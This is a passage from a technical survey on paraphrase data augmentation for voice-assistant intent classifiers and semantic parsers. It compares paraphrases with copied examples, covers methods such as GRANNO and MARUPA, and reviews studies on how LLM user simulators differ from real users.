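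Yu, Arkoudas and Hamza (2020), in *Delexicalized Paraphrase Generation*, also worked on Alexa, but on *skills*, the features that outside developers build. A developer supplies sample sentences with placeholders, such as "search for {comedian}", and the paraphraser writes others, such as "find {comedian}". Alexa turns the samples into rules that recognise exactly matching requests, and also uses them to train a statistical model that handles the rest.

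The study's headline figure of 1.29% is the share of live requests that matched a rule only after the best paraphraser for this purpose added about 12,200 rules. These were 1,669 of 129,599 requests, or about 4% of the 40,109 that no rule had matched before. The paraphraser therefore wrote some sentences exactly as users say them, but the figure does not mean that accuracy rose by 1.29 points, since the statistical model may already have understood many of those requests.

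For the statistical model, another version of the paraphraser worked best and cut the semantic error rate by 3.65% relative to the baseline. Of the 88 skills, 44 improved and 34 got worse. Skills with fewer sample sentences tended to benefit more, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). In one harmful case, the paraphraser wrote "play ambient sound {item}" for a general sound-playing intent, although the skill had a separate intent for ambient sounds. Yu and colleagues did not compare paraphrases with copies.

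### How much real data paraphrases can replace

In a conversation, a paraphrase must also fit what the system has just said. *Paraphrase Augmented Task-Oriented Dialog Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that asks, "Do you prefer a cheap or expensive restaurant?" A user might naturally reply "Cheap please" but not "Could you find me a cheap restaurant?", although both express the same request.

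PARG trains a paraphraser together with a response generator, a model that tracks the user's request and writes the assistant's reply. The paraphraser learns from pairs of user utterances, which are treated as possible paraphrases only if they concern the same subject, mention the same slots and follow the same kind of system message. It also learns from errors in the reply, which pushes it towards paraphrases that help the response generator.

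The PARG experiments used MultiWOZ and a score that combines task completion with the similarity of the replies to reference replies. With 20% of the training data, PARG raised the score from 0.862 to 0.909. With half the data it raised the score from 0.948 to 0.995, and with all of it from 1.009 to 1.038. PARG with half the data scored nearly as high as the original system with all of it. The gain was the same at 20% and 50%, so it did not grow steadily as data became scarcer.

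Only part of this improvement comes from rewording. Training the two models separately lowered the full-data score from 1.038 to 1.028. Removing the filter for bad paraphrases lowered it to 0.999, below the score with no paraphrases. PARG also runs its paraphraser when answering users and passes the paraphraser's internal state to the response generator, so the comparison changes both the model and the data. Gao and colleagues compared PARG with five other augmentation methods, but not with copied examples.

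Okur, Sahay and Nachman (2022), in *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System*, worked on an assistant at Intel that teaches children arithmetic through games. A classifier trained on one game's 1,927 example utterances, covering 14 intents, scored an F1 of 95.6. Adding three to ten paraphrases of every utterance lowered this slightly, to about 95, while paraphrasing only the six rarest intents raised it to as much as 96.4. Keeping only paraphrases that an initial classifier assigned to the original utterance's intent with at least 0.9 confidence raised F1 to 99.4.

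The last result may be too optimistic. The researchers say they trained the initial classifier on the original dataset. If that dataset included the sentences later used for testing, they influenced which paraphrases were kept. Switching to a newer classifier raised F1 by 5 points before any augmentation, more than the best paraphrases did.

Okur and colleagues then varied the amount of real data. With ten paraphrases per utterance, the classifier reached an F1 of 80 with about 15% of the real training data (roughly 230 utterances), compared with at least 35% (roughly 540) without paraphrases. To reach 90, it needed about 40% with paraphrases and 70% without. But the augmented training set was up to eleven times as large, and they did not test whether repeating the real utterances would have had the same effect.

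### Separating rewording from extra training

Training updates a model's parameters after each small batch of examples. With 100 seeds and batches of ten, one pass through the data gives 10 updates, and adding five paraphrases per seed raises this to 60. If models with and without paraphrases train for the same number of passes, the augmented one receives six times as many updates and may do better for that reason alone.

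Three controls help to isolate the effect of rewording:

- **Duplicated examples.** The comparison model trains on copies of the seeds, as many as there are paraphrases. Copying keeps the size of the training set and the balance between intents the same, so that only the wording differs.
- **Equal update counts.** Both models receive the same number of updates, for example by giving the unaugmented model more passes. Copies achieve this automatically if the number of passes is fixed, but not if each model stops when its own score stops improving.
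- **The same real examples.** Both models use the same labelled sentences, including any used to tune settings or decide when to stop.

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested how much augmentation still helps when the baseline is well trained. They tuned BERT's settings without augmentation and stopped training only after 50 passes without improvement. On Snips, this unaugmented BERT reached 66.8, compared with 48.6 in earlier work. They then added several kinds of augmented data to this baseline. The table gives results with about ten real examples in total, or two per intent for Snips.

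| Training data | Snips | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 78.5 | 51.1 |
| With copies | 77.7 | 51.0 |
| With back-translations | 75.0 | 48.8 |
| With GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 80.2 | 51.7 |
| With new sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing three examples | 87.2 | 60.7 |
| With more real examples | 94.0 | 66.1 |

On average, neither back-translation nor paraphrasing did appreciably better than copying the seed examples. Newly generated sentences helped much more, probably because they are not tied to the content of a particular seed, but additional real examples were better still. The generated sentences failed on one kind of task, detecting irony in tweets, where GPT-3.5's examples did not sound like real ones.

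The experiment's "ten-example" models relied on more real data than their name suggests, because the researchers used hundreds of other labelled sentences to decide when to stop training. When they trained on those sentences instead, the average rose to 75.8 without augmentation and 78.6 with copies. A developer who has a few hundred labelled requests should therefore train on most of them before paraphrasing any.

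Paraphrasing can improve accuracy where duplicating examples does not. *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification of German Conversational Agents*, by Rentschler, Riedl and colleagues, tested both on an accounting chatbot with 20 intents and about 44 examples of each. Across ten random splits of the data, adding two copies of each utterance lowered F1 by 2.1 points, while back-translation through Dutch, Italian and French raised it by 3.6. The researchers combined those three languages because they had scored best, which inflates the gain. Back-translation through all seven languages they tried raised F1 by only 0.6 points. Scores for some intents also varied widely between splits. F1 for the "reject" intent ranged from 0 to 0.89 before augmentation, so results from a single split could have been misleading.

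Radliński and colleagues compared copied examples with reworded ones in their study of emotion labels. They added data only for the five rarest emotions, which had between 75 and 291 examples each. Without extra data, a small classifier called DistilBERT scored an F1 of 0.174 on those emotions. The table lists these results with those of the other studies that made the same comparison.

| Study | Change with copies | Change with rewording |
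|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, average of five features | 6.3% fewer errors | 10.1% fewer errors |
| Jolly and colleagues, slots on Snips | +11.5 points | +12.6 points |
| Piedboeuf and Langlais, ten examples | −0.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Rentschler and colleagues | −2.1 points | +3.6 points |
| Radliński and colleagues, DistilBERT | +13.3 points | +13.3 (GPT-4 paraphrases), +21.3 (DeepL back-translation) |

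Copies helped most when new or rare labels had far fewer examples than the others. When the data were balanced and the baseline was well trained, neither copies nor paraphrases helped much.

Each of these studies compared models trained on the same real examples. None describes directly holding the number of training updates constant, although adding copies of the real examples comes close, as does Piedboeuf and Langlais's long training of their baseline.

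### When cheap methods match costly ones

Back-translation did better overall than prompted paraphrasing in Radliński and colleagues' study, but the ranking depended on the classifier. With DistilBERT, DeepL back-translation had the best score on the rare emotions, 0.387. With LaBSE, a GPT-3.5 paraphrasing prompt was slightly ahead of DeepL, at 0.388 against 0.377. Of the twelve combinations of paraphrasing prompt and classifier, only one clearly beat five-fold copying and one tied with it, while back-translation beat copying in seven of ten. DeepL's small changes may be enough for emotions, where a freer paraphrase can alter the tone.

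Cegin and colleagues made a larger comparison in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*. They trained 267,300 classifiers on six datasets, two of which contain assistant requests. They used 5 to 100 seeds per label and generated 1 to 15 new sentences per seed. They mainly compared paraphrases from a language model (GPT-3.5 or Llama 3) with BERT word insertion, in which BERT adds words that fit the sentence.

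When the researchers trained all of the classifier's parameters, the language model's paraphrases gave 2–11% higher accuracy than word insertion with 5 to 20 seed examples per label, and 0.5–4% higher accuracy with 30 or more. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, and the advantage depended on the classifier. With BERT, paraphrases gave significantly higher accuracy in 101 comparisons and significantly lower accuracy in 8. With RoBERTa, the counts were 51 and 25. RoBERTa is more thoroughly pretrained and was the most accurate of the three classifiers in about 80% of cases.

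Cegin and colleagues therefore recommend language models only for the smallest datasets. The accuracy results support this, since the cheap method works about as well with more seeds. That is a stronger reason to choose the older methods than a price difference of a few dollars. On the Facebook navigation requests, however, paraphrases were significantly better in 20 comparisons and significantly worse in 2, even with RoBERTa, so a developer of an assistant may see a larger benefit than the average suggests.

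In Inoshita's benchmark, reusing real sentences was the best method for rare labels, and it remained the best when Qwen, a model from another family, replaced Llama as the generator. Reuse is therefore a sensible first step for rare intents, since it requires almost no extra resources and cannot introduce a wrong label.

### Why the gains shrink

A paraphrase helps only if it contains a wording that the real examples lack and that the model would otherwise misunderstand. Suppose a share $p$ of users choose a particular wording, and the model misunderstands it with probability $f$ when the wording is missing from its training data. With $n$ real examples drawn at random, the expected share of requests lost is

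$$f \, p \, (1-p)^n.$$

The last factor is the chance that none of the $n$ examples uses the wording. If 5% of users say "get me up" instead of "wake me up", a set of ten examples will lack that wording 60% of the time, and a set of 100 will lack it 0.6% of the time. In the worst case, where $f$ is 1, a perfect paraphrase can correct 3% of requests at ten examples but only 0.03% at 100.

Rare wordings take more labelled examples to cover. A wording that 0.5% of users choose is still missing from 100 examples 61% of the time, but adding it can correct the handling of at most 0.3% of requests on average. These losses can add up because users have many rare wordings. However, a generator can recover them only by producing the wordings that users choose.

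Better pretrained models lower $f$. A classifier that counts short sequences of words, like the one Cho and colleagues used, learns that "get me up" and "wake me up" are similar only from training examples of both, whereas BERT has already learned this from general text. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) cites earlier work in which many augmentation methods brought no gain with large pretrained models, because these models were already insensitive to the changes. The small advantage of paraphrases with RoBERTa fits this explanation.

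The harm from paraphrases does not shrink in the same way. If 5% of them have the wrong label, that share stays the same however many real examples there are, and a large generated set can pull the classifier towards the generator's style. Augmentation can therefore lower accuracy when real data are plentiful, which is a reason to add fewer sentences as the dataset grows. *EDA* (2019) recommends 16 edited copies per sentence for a training set of 500 and four for a set of 5,000 or more.

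Amazon's after-launch results are a partial exception. For announcements, paraphrases cut errors by 19.1% with a tenth of the labelled user data and by 22.7% with all of it. These are relative reductions, so if the error rate fell as data was added, the same percentage would mean fewer corrected requests. The paraphraser also had more real requests to reword as the data grew.

### When a small classifier is still worth training

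In 2026 a developer can often skip this work by giving a large language model the list of intents and asking it to choose one. This is the better option for a new product with few users or a list of intents that changes every week, because it needs little or no training data.

A small classifier makes more sense than prompting a language model when the intents are stable and the volume is high. Piedboeuf and Langlais note that a trained classifier is cheaper to deploy, though they allow that a language model may label some tasks better. Paraphrasing the training data costs a few dollars once, while prompting costs money for every request. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per request, choosing intents would cost $1,000 a day for an assistant that handles a million daily requests.

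Speed, privacy and control can matter as much as price. A small model can run on a phone or speaker without sending the user's words elsewhere, and it can only return an intent from its list. The developer can also set a minimum confidence score for each feature, as Amazon did, so that the assistant declines to act when the model's score is too low. Researchers are still working on training such classifiers from very little data, and Castillo-López and colleagues start from two to five real examples per intent. The choice of augmentation method matters most at that size, and a developer can also use the large model to write new examples instead of paraphrasing the few that exist.

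## Why models trained on paraphrases can fail on real users' language

Most of the accuracy gains described so far come from tests on familiar wording, and a model can do well on such tests but badly with real users. Herzig and Berant measured this problem for the Overnight method, in which a grammar generates canonical utterances and crowd workers reword them. They applied the method to the subjects of two question sets, GeoQuery (United States geography) and Scholar (academic publications), paid for 7,140 paraphrases in all, and trained a semantic parser on the results.

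The parser got more than 80% of held-out paraphrases right, but only 61.9% of GeoQuery's own questions and 40.8% of Scholar's. The same kind of parser reached 86.3% on GeoQuery and 83.4% on Scholar when it was trained on labelled questions from those datasets.

To find where the missing points went, Herzig and Berant separated what people ask for from how they word it. Every training example pairs an utterance $x$ with a logical form $z$, and the probability of a pair is

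$$p(x, z) = p(z)\, p(x \mid z).$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability that someone makes the request $z$, and $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that they word it as $x$. In real use, users determine both. In Overnight, the grammar determines $p(z)$ and the workers determine $p(x \mid z)$. Herzig and Berant call the difference between the grammar's requests and users' requests the *logical form mismatch*, and the difference between the workers' wording and users' wording the *language mismatch*.

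Paraphrasing can reduce only the language mismatch. A paraphrase has the same logical form as its seed, so collecting ten paraphrases of every seed instead of one leaves the same requests in the same proportions. Likewise, if an intent classifier's seeds contain too many examples of some intents and none of others, the paraphrased data will too.

### Requests that the grammar misses

The grammar generated requests that looked little like those in the datasets. Negation, as in "state with no rivers", occurred in 55% of the generated GeoQuery examples and 1% of the real ones, while counting occurred in 2% and 10%, respectively. The grammar also produced requests that were valid but pointless, such as "total publication year of paper whose keyphrase is semantic parsing", which adds up the years. Herzig and Berant read 100 generated GeoQuery examples and judged 31 of them unlikely to come from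 a user.

Pointless requests waste money and are hard to paraphrase, but missing requests did more damage. To count the missing requests, Herzig and Berant replaced the names in each logical form with their types, which leaves a *template*. "Cities in California" and "cities in Texas" share a template, while "the largest city in California" has a different one. A real question is covered if its template occurs in the generated data. Coverage depends on how many grammar steps a logical form may take, which they call its depth.

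| Maximum depth | GeoQuery examples generated | Real GeoQuery questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 166 | 51.7% |
| 5 | 4,480 | 76.5% |
| 6 | 249,617 | 89.4% |
| 7 | 2,086,830 | 94.1% |

The Overnight method requires a person to reword every generated example, so Herzig and Berant stopped at depth 5. At their rate of six cents per paraphrase, depth 6 would have cost about $15,000 for GeoQuery alone.

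The parser trained at depth 5 answered 78.7% of the covered GeoQuery questions correctly and 10.7% of the uncovered ones. Its expected accuracy on the whole set is therefore

$$0.765 \times 78.7 + 0.235 \times 10.7 \approx 60.2 + 2.5 \approx 63,$$

which is close to the 61.9% it scored on the separate test questions. If it had done as well on uncovered questions as on covered ones, it would have scored about 79%, so the missing templates cost about 16 points. On Scholar the grammar covered 63.7% of the questions, and the parser got 65.6% of those right but only 5.2% of the rest.

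Herzig and Berant's parser, trained on short canonical utterances, almost never handled longer requests, although Wang and colleagues had hoped that such a parser would.

### Wording that paraphrasers do not use

To measure the language mismatch alone, Herzig and Berant kept the requests fixed. They took the true logical form of every training question, so that the distribution of logical forms, $p(z)$, was exactly right, and used the grammar to generate a canonical utterance for each. Twelve graduate students in natural language processing then paraphrased these utterances. The researchers told them to make their sentences significantly different from the originals and corrected typos afterwards. Crowd workers would be unlikely to write better paraphrases.

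| Training questions | GeoQuery | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| Students' rewordings of the same logical forms | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| Overnight paraphrases by crowd workers | 61.9 | 40.8 |

Changing only the wording of the training questions lowered the score by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar. The rest of Overnight's deficit on GeoQuery is 15.8 points, almost exactly the amount expected from the missing templates. On Scholar the rest is 32.7 points, and missing templates explain only about 22 of them. Pointless requests and less careful paraphrasers probably account for some of the remainder.

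The students' sentences were correct but followed the canonical utterances too closely, as crowd workers' paraphrases do. For one Scholar request, a worker asked for the paper with "a deep learning keyphrase that has the most recent publication year", while a real user wrote "Most recent deep learning papers."

Better pretraining narrowed the gap. The parsers in the table used ELMo, a language model that represents each word according to the sentence around it. With GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed representation, the students' rewordings lowered scores by 13.3 points on GeoQuery and 11.0 on Scholar. A model that has already learned that "most recent" and "has the largest publication year" can mean the same thing has less need to learn this from its training sentences.

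These losses may not come only from the difference between paraphrases and real users' language. The parser trained on real questions was also tested on questions from the same source, so it could benefit from any habits that the source's writers shared. Scholar also includes paraphrases by crowd workers, which its creators added to questions from people using a parser.

### Genie and the drop from paraphrase tests to realistic commands

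*Genie* (Campagna, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar drop for Almond, a virtual assistant that accepts commands linking several services, such as "when I modify a file in Dropbox, send a Slack message". Almond's parser translates each command into a short program. The 131 functions combine into hundreds of thousands of programs, so paying for paraphrases of them all is infeasible.

The researchers first followed the older method, writing one sentence template for each function and having crowd workers reword the results. Trained on 8,195 paraphrases, the parser correctly interpreted 95% of new paraphrases whose programs matched those in training, but only 48% of paraphrases that combined functions in new ways and about 40% of realistic commands. Collecting more paraphrases in the same way did not help because they added little variety.

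Campagna and colleagues had no live traffic, so they approximated it with two sets of commands. For the first, they showed crowd workers a sheet of example phrases for 15 randomly chosen services, took it away so the workers could not copy the phrases, and asked for commands the workers would find useful. For the second, they used IFTTT, a website where people build rules that connect apps and describe each rule in a sentence. They edited these descriptions into commands, for instance by replacing "your light" with "my light".

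They then built a much larger training set. Developers wrote 1,119 templates, about 8.5 per function, and software combined these into 1.7 million synthesised sentences, each with its program. Crowd workers wrote 24,451 paraphrases of a sample of these sentences. The table shows the percentage of commands for which the parser produced exactly the right program, averaged over three training runs. All the commands in the paraphrase test combine functions in ways that do not occur in training.

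| Training data | Paraphrase test | Commands written from memory | IFTTT commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 82 | 46 | 49 |
| Synthesised sentences only | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Both | 87 | 62 | 63 |

On the paraphrase test, training on paraphrases beat training on synthesised sentences by 34 points. On realistic commands, training on synthesised sentences did slightly better, but the two realistic sets contain only 227 and 113 commands, and the IFTTT difference amounts to about two of them. The loss of the 34-point lead still needs explaining.

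Crowd workers wrote the paraphrase test sentences the same way they wrote the training paraphrases, by rewording synthesised sentences. A parser trained on paraphrases had therefore been trained on the words and phrasings these workers preferred. The synthesised sentences contain only 770 distinct words, compared with 2,104 when the paraphrases are included, so the test contained many words that a parser trained only on synthesised sentences had not seen in training.

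People who write commands without a sentence to paraphrase share fewer of the paraphrasers' habits, so a parser benefits less from learning those habits. They also ask for a wider range of things, which the synthesised data covered better, with 77,716 distinct programs. The paraphrases covered only a sample, which the researchers had weighted towards commands that workers could easily understand. The researchers concluded that the parser trained only on paraphrases had overfitted its small training set.

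Real commands can also differ from the training data in both logical form and language. The parser trained on both kinds of data got 87% of the paraphrase test right, although every combination of functions in the test was new to it. On a larger set of realistic commands, it got 77% right when the program had occurred in training and 30% when it had not. Campagna and colleagues attribute part of this failure to words such as "autoreply" and "forward", whose meaning cannot be built from the phrases for separate functions. A worker rewording a sentence that spells out each step may never think of such a verb.

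### GRANNO: matching real questions to canonical ones

Herzig and Berant's remedy, GRANNO (short for grammar-driven annotation), changes the workers' task. Instead of writing a sentence for a canonical utterance, a worker reads a real question and picks the canonical utterance that means the same. The training questions then have real wording, and they contain the requests that people actually make. The procedure has four steps:

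1. The grammar generates canonical utterances up to depth 6, about 350,000 for the two subjects. This depth is affordable because nobody has to reword them.
2. Software compares each unlabelled question with the canonical utterances and selects the five most similar.
3. A worker chooses the one with the same meaning, or none.
4. The workers' choices train a better similarity model, which also learns from the closest canonical utterances that they did not choose. The process repeats with the questions that are still unlabelled, until a round adds no new labels.

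In this way workers labelled 89% of the original training questions. The table compares the resulting parser with the others.

| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 61.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| GRANNO | 72.0 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| GRANNO with simulated workers who make no mistakes | 79.1 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Full labels by experts | 86.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |

GRANNO closed more than half of the gap to full supervision and cost $155, compared with $515 for Overnight. It cost less because recognising a paraphrase is quicker than writing one, and because the researchers needed 2,594 judgements instead of 7,140 paraphrases.

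Workers' mistakes explain about five of the points still missing, though some of these mistakes are debatable. In the first round, workers sometimes chose a canonical utterance when the official answer was not on their list, and 61% of those choices meant the same as the official answer. Other mistakes came from ambiguous questions, such as "What is the lowest elevation in California?", which could be answered with a place or a height.

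GRANNO needs real questions to start with, and the $155 doesn't include the cost of getting them. Herzig and Berant suggest search logs or people trying out a prototype, but a company about to launch a feature has no logs. GRANNO also depends on its first similarity measure, which put the right canonical utterance among the top five for only about half of the questions.

Herzig and Berant also tried a cheaper alternative. They let the Overnight parser label the real questions it was most confident about and retrained it on those labels, but they could not get good results. The parser got 60% of Scholar questions wrong, so it was a poor source of labels for them.

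### Adding users' idioms to the grammar

Yin, Wieting and colleagues (2021), in *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser*, tried to reduce both mismatches without training on any real questions. They added rules for idioms to the grammar, so that it could produce "most recent" as well as "has the largest publication year", and "author that works on NLP" as well as "author that writes paper whose topic is NLP". They then used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how natural each canonical utterance was, and kept 1% or less of them. A trained rewriter paraphrased these, and a parser from an earlier round of training filtered the paraphrases.

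The resulting parser scored 74.1% on GeoQuery and 75.5% on Scholar. GRANNO scored 69.4% and 68.3%, and a parser trained on real labelled questions scored 81.9% and 79.7%. Much of the improvement came from the idioms. Adding the rules for superlatives such as "most recent" raised accuracy on Scholar by about ten points. Choosing canonical utterances at random instead of by naturalness lowered Scholar accuracy by about eight points.

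Missing templates also hurt this parser, though less than they hurt Herzig and Berant's. It correctly answered 82% of covered questions on both datasets, but only 50% of uncovered questions on Scholar and 38% on GeoQuery. About a third of the generated examples were still requests that users would be unlikely to make, and the rewriter paraphrased only about 30% of those correctly, compared with 70% of the plausible ones. The filter also at first rejected about 40% of the correct paraphrases, especially those that turned a statement into a question, a change real users make all the time.

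Choosing which idioms to write rules for takes a user study or a sample of real data, according to Yin and colleagues. The method therefore still relies on users' language, though it needs much less of it.

Automatic paraphrases can come close to human ones in this kind of system. In *AutoQA*, Xu, Semnani and colleagues (2020) trained parsers for database questions entirely on synthesised sentences and machine paraphrases. These parsers got 62.9% of natural questions right, 6.4% lower than parsers trained with experts' annotations and crowd workers' paraphrases. Both kinds of parser still got many questions wrong, so replacing human paraphrasers does not by itself solve the problem.

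### MARUPA: learning from users who try again

When a deployed assistant misunderstands users, they often rephrase what they said. *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations* (Falke, Boese and colleagues, 2020) describes MARUPA, a system built at Amazon that turns these repeated attempts into labelled examples.

Suppose a user says "we decided to listen to the weeknd's blinding lights" and the assistant can't find the song. The user then says "play blinding lights by the weekend", which works. MARUPA looks for pairs of requests like these, made within 30 seconds of each other. One classifier checks that they are paraphrases, and another checks that the assistant failed on the first and succeeded on the second. MARUPA then copies the intent from the successful request to the failed one and transfers the slot labels by matching words with similar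 spelling. It keeps an example only if the same failed wording appeared at least ten times and received the same labels at least 80% of the time.

A failed request is valuable because it contains a real user's wording that the current model can't interpret, and the user has in effect supplied the label. A paraphrase generator has no information about which wordings fail.

Falke and colleagues retrained the assistant's models for three languages with the new examples. The table gives the relative change in error rate, so a negative number means fewer errors.

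| Language | Examples added | All test requests | Requests that occurred once | Requests that occurred two or three times | Held-out MARUPA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70,000 | −0.01% | +0.47% | −2.91% | −79.5% |
| Italian | 71,000 | +0.08% | +0.11% | +0.42% | −91.3% |
| Hindi | 2,000 | +0.53% | +0.40% | +1.39% | −72.6% |

The impressive-looking results in the last column were measured on examples that MARUPA itself had collected and labelled. The old model fails on these almost by definition, and a new model that repeated a systematic labelling error would be scored as correct. On the ordinary test set, which people labelled, the overall effect was negligible. German improved on fairly rare requests, Italian hardly changed, and Hindi became slightly worse. Hindi was the newest of the three, with fewer users and a weaker model to supply the labels.

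The researchers argue that the test set is too small to show the full benefit, because many of the collected wordings are too rare to appear in it. This is plausible, since a large assistant receives a huge number of rare wordings, but the effect on such wordings in general has not been measured.

A separate simulation with Snips commands supports taking labels from the successful wording. The researchers paired rare wordings with common ones and trained the model on the rare ones it was likely to misinterpret. The share of commands with every label right rose by 3.1 points when labels were projected from the common wording, but fell by 1.2 points when the model labeled the rare wording itself.

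MARUPA can learn only from users who rephrase a failed request. Someone who gives up after one failure provides no paraphrase pair, and a request that the assistant misunderstands in every wording never receives a label.

### Rewriting messages in the style of chatbot users

Language models can imitate a style on request, so developers might be able to ask them for paraphrases that sound like users. *Mind the Gap* includes a direct test of this. Amazon researchers trained an intent model on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. People write less politely and less grammatically to chatbots than to human agents.

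The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite every training message twice, once in a terse, careless style and once in a formal, elaborate one. A polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse version. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with training on the original messages.

| Training data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
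| Formal rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Originals, terse rewrites and formal rewrites | +2.9% |

Training on the terse rewrites alone made the model worse, even though they were meant to resemble the test messages. One likely reason is that the rewrites exaggerated how users write to chatbots. Messages to chatbots scored about 5% lower for grammar than messages to human agents, and barely 1% lower for variety of vocabulary. The rewrites scored 16% and 13% lower. The model also had no real messages to learn from.

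Training on the combined set did help on real users' wording. But that set was three times as large as the original, and the researchers did not try training on copies of the original messages, so the gain may have come partly from repetition. The gain corresponds to at most about 39 of the 1,357 test messages.

One experiment left the model unchanged and rewrote users' messages into the style of its training data before it read them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%, perhaps because the rewriting removed clues to what the user wanted.

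### How simulated users differ from real ones

Much recent evidence about generated user language comes from *user simulators*, language models that play the user in a conversation so that developers can train or test an assistant without recruiting people. A simulator receives a goal and puts it into words, so in Herzig and Berant's terms it supplies $p(x \mid z)$.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 language models. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The table compares the people's messages with GPT-4o's.

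| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give all the details at once. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might say "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". This made the agent's work easier. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and a higher percentage with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

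The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of overall similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The people were playing customers from written instructions, so their wording may be closer to the task descriptions than real customers' wording. The gap between the simulator and real customers could therefore be larger.

Newer and larger models have not closed the gap between simulated and real users. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They sorted descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, with 0 meaning no difference. Two sets of real users differed by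 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the general-purpose models, differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing.

The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they requested and the background they gave, but were much further off in communication style, which includes tone, length and politeness. Model size did not reliably predict how close a simulator came, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures describe behaviour over a whole conversation and only partly reflect wording. When the researchers compared the raw text of the messages instead, all the simulators looked close to real users. The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary, because each simulator had the same goal as the person it was imitating.

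Models trained as assistants seem to be particularly bad at sounding like users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instructed several of these models to keep messages short, spread information over several turns and make occasional typing errors. A detector of machine-written text still put the average probability that a person wrote their opening messages at 0–3%, compared with 90% for real users' messages. GPT-4o's opening messages also had less varied vocabulary, scoring 74 against 94 for people.

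Naous and colleagues then trained a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Its vocabulary was as varied as that of real users, and the detector gave its messages an average of 80%. In mathematics and coding tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Wording is only part of the reason, because UserLM-8b also left out optional details and added demands that were not in the task.

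### Training with simulated users and testing with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether generated user language prepares a system for real users, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant through conversations with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. A third simulator, trained on a later collection of real messages, was not used to train any assistant.

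Language-model judges scored each assistant's conversations from 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a row because some simulators are easier to talk to than others.

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model of real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model trained on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
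| Model trained on later real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When the role-playing model acted as the user, the assistant trained with it improved by 20 points. Then 283 people held writing conversations with the assistants and chose between their replies. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real messages 58.1% of the time. As with Genie's paraphrase test, the score on wording from the generator used in training barely predicted the results with people.

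A stronger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger model trained on real messages did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger assistant model writes more fluently without writing more like a user. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. This rose to 59.9% when the role-playing model began each conversation with a real user's opening message, while the assistant trained with the model of real messages won 68.4% of the time.

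Training on real messages does not always solve the problem. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the similarity index, below most of the general-purpose models. Its messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers as people's did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The researchers attribute these results to its weakness at following detailed instructions. It had learned from open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, and real messages from one setting may not teach a model how people talk in another.

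Prompting with a few real examples takes fewer resources. In an experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), putting 14 real utterances in a simulator's prompt raised the similarity of its style to people's from 0.88 to 0.97, though the simulated users still gave exact details, such as board coordinates, more often than people did. Describing users' habits to the model without examples can make the imitation worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their own findings, some features moved closer to people's, but its similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

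A developer who has collected some real messages therefore has to decide how to use them. Campagna and colleagues used their realistic commands only for tuning and testing, and trained on synthesised and paraphrased sentences. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping one set of human conversations for improving a simulator and another for checking it, because a simulator tested on the same conversations it was tuned on would look more realistic than it is.

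## How much rewording still costs assistants and agents built on language models

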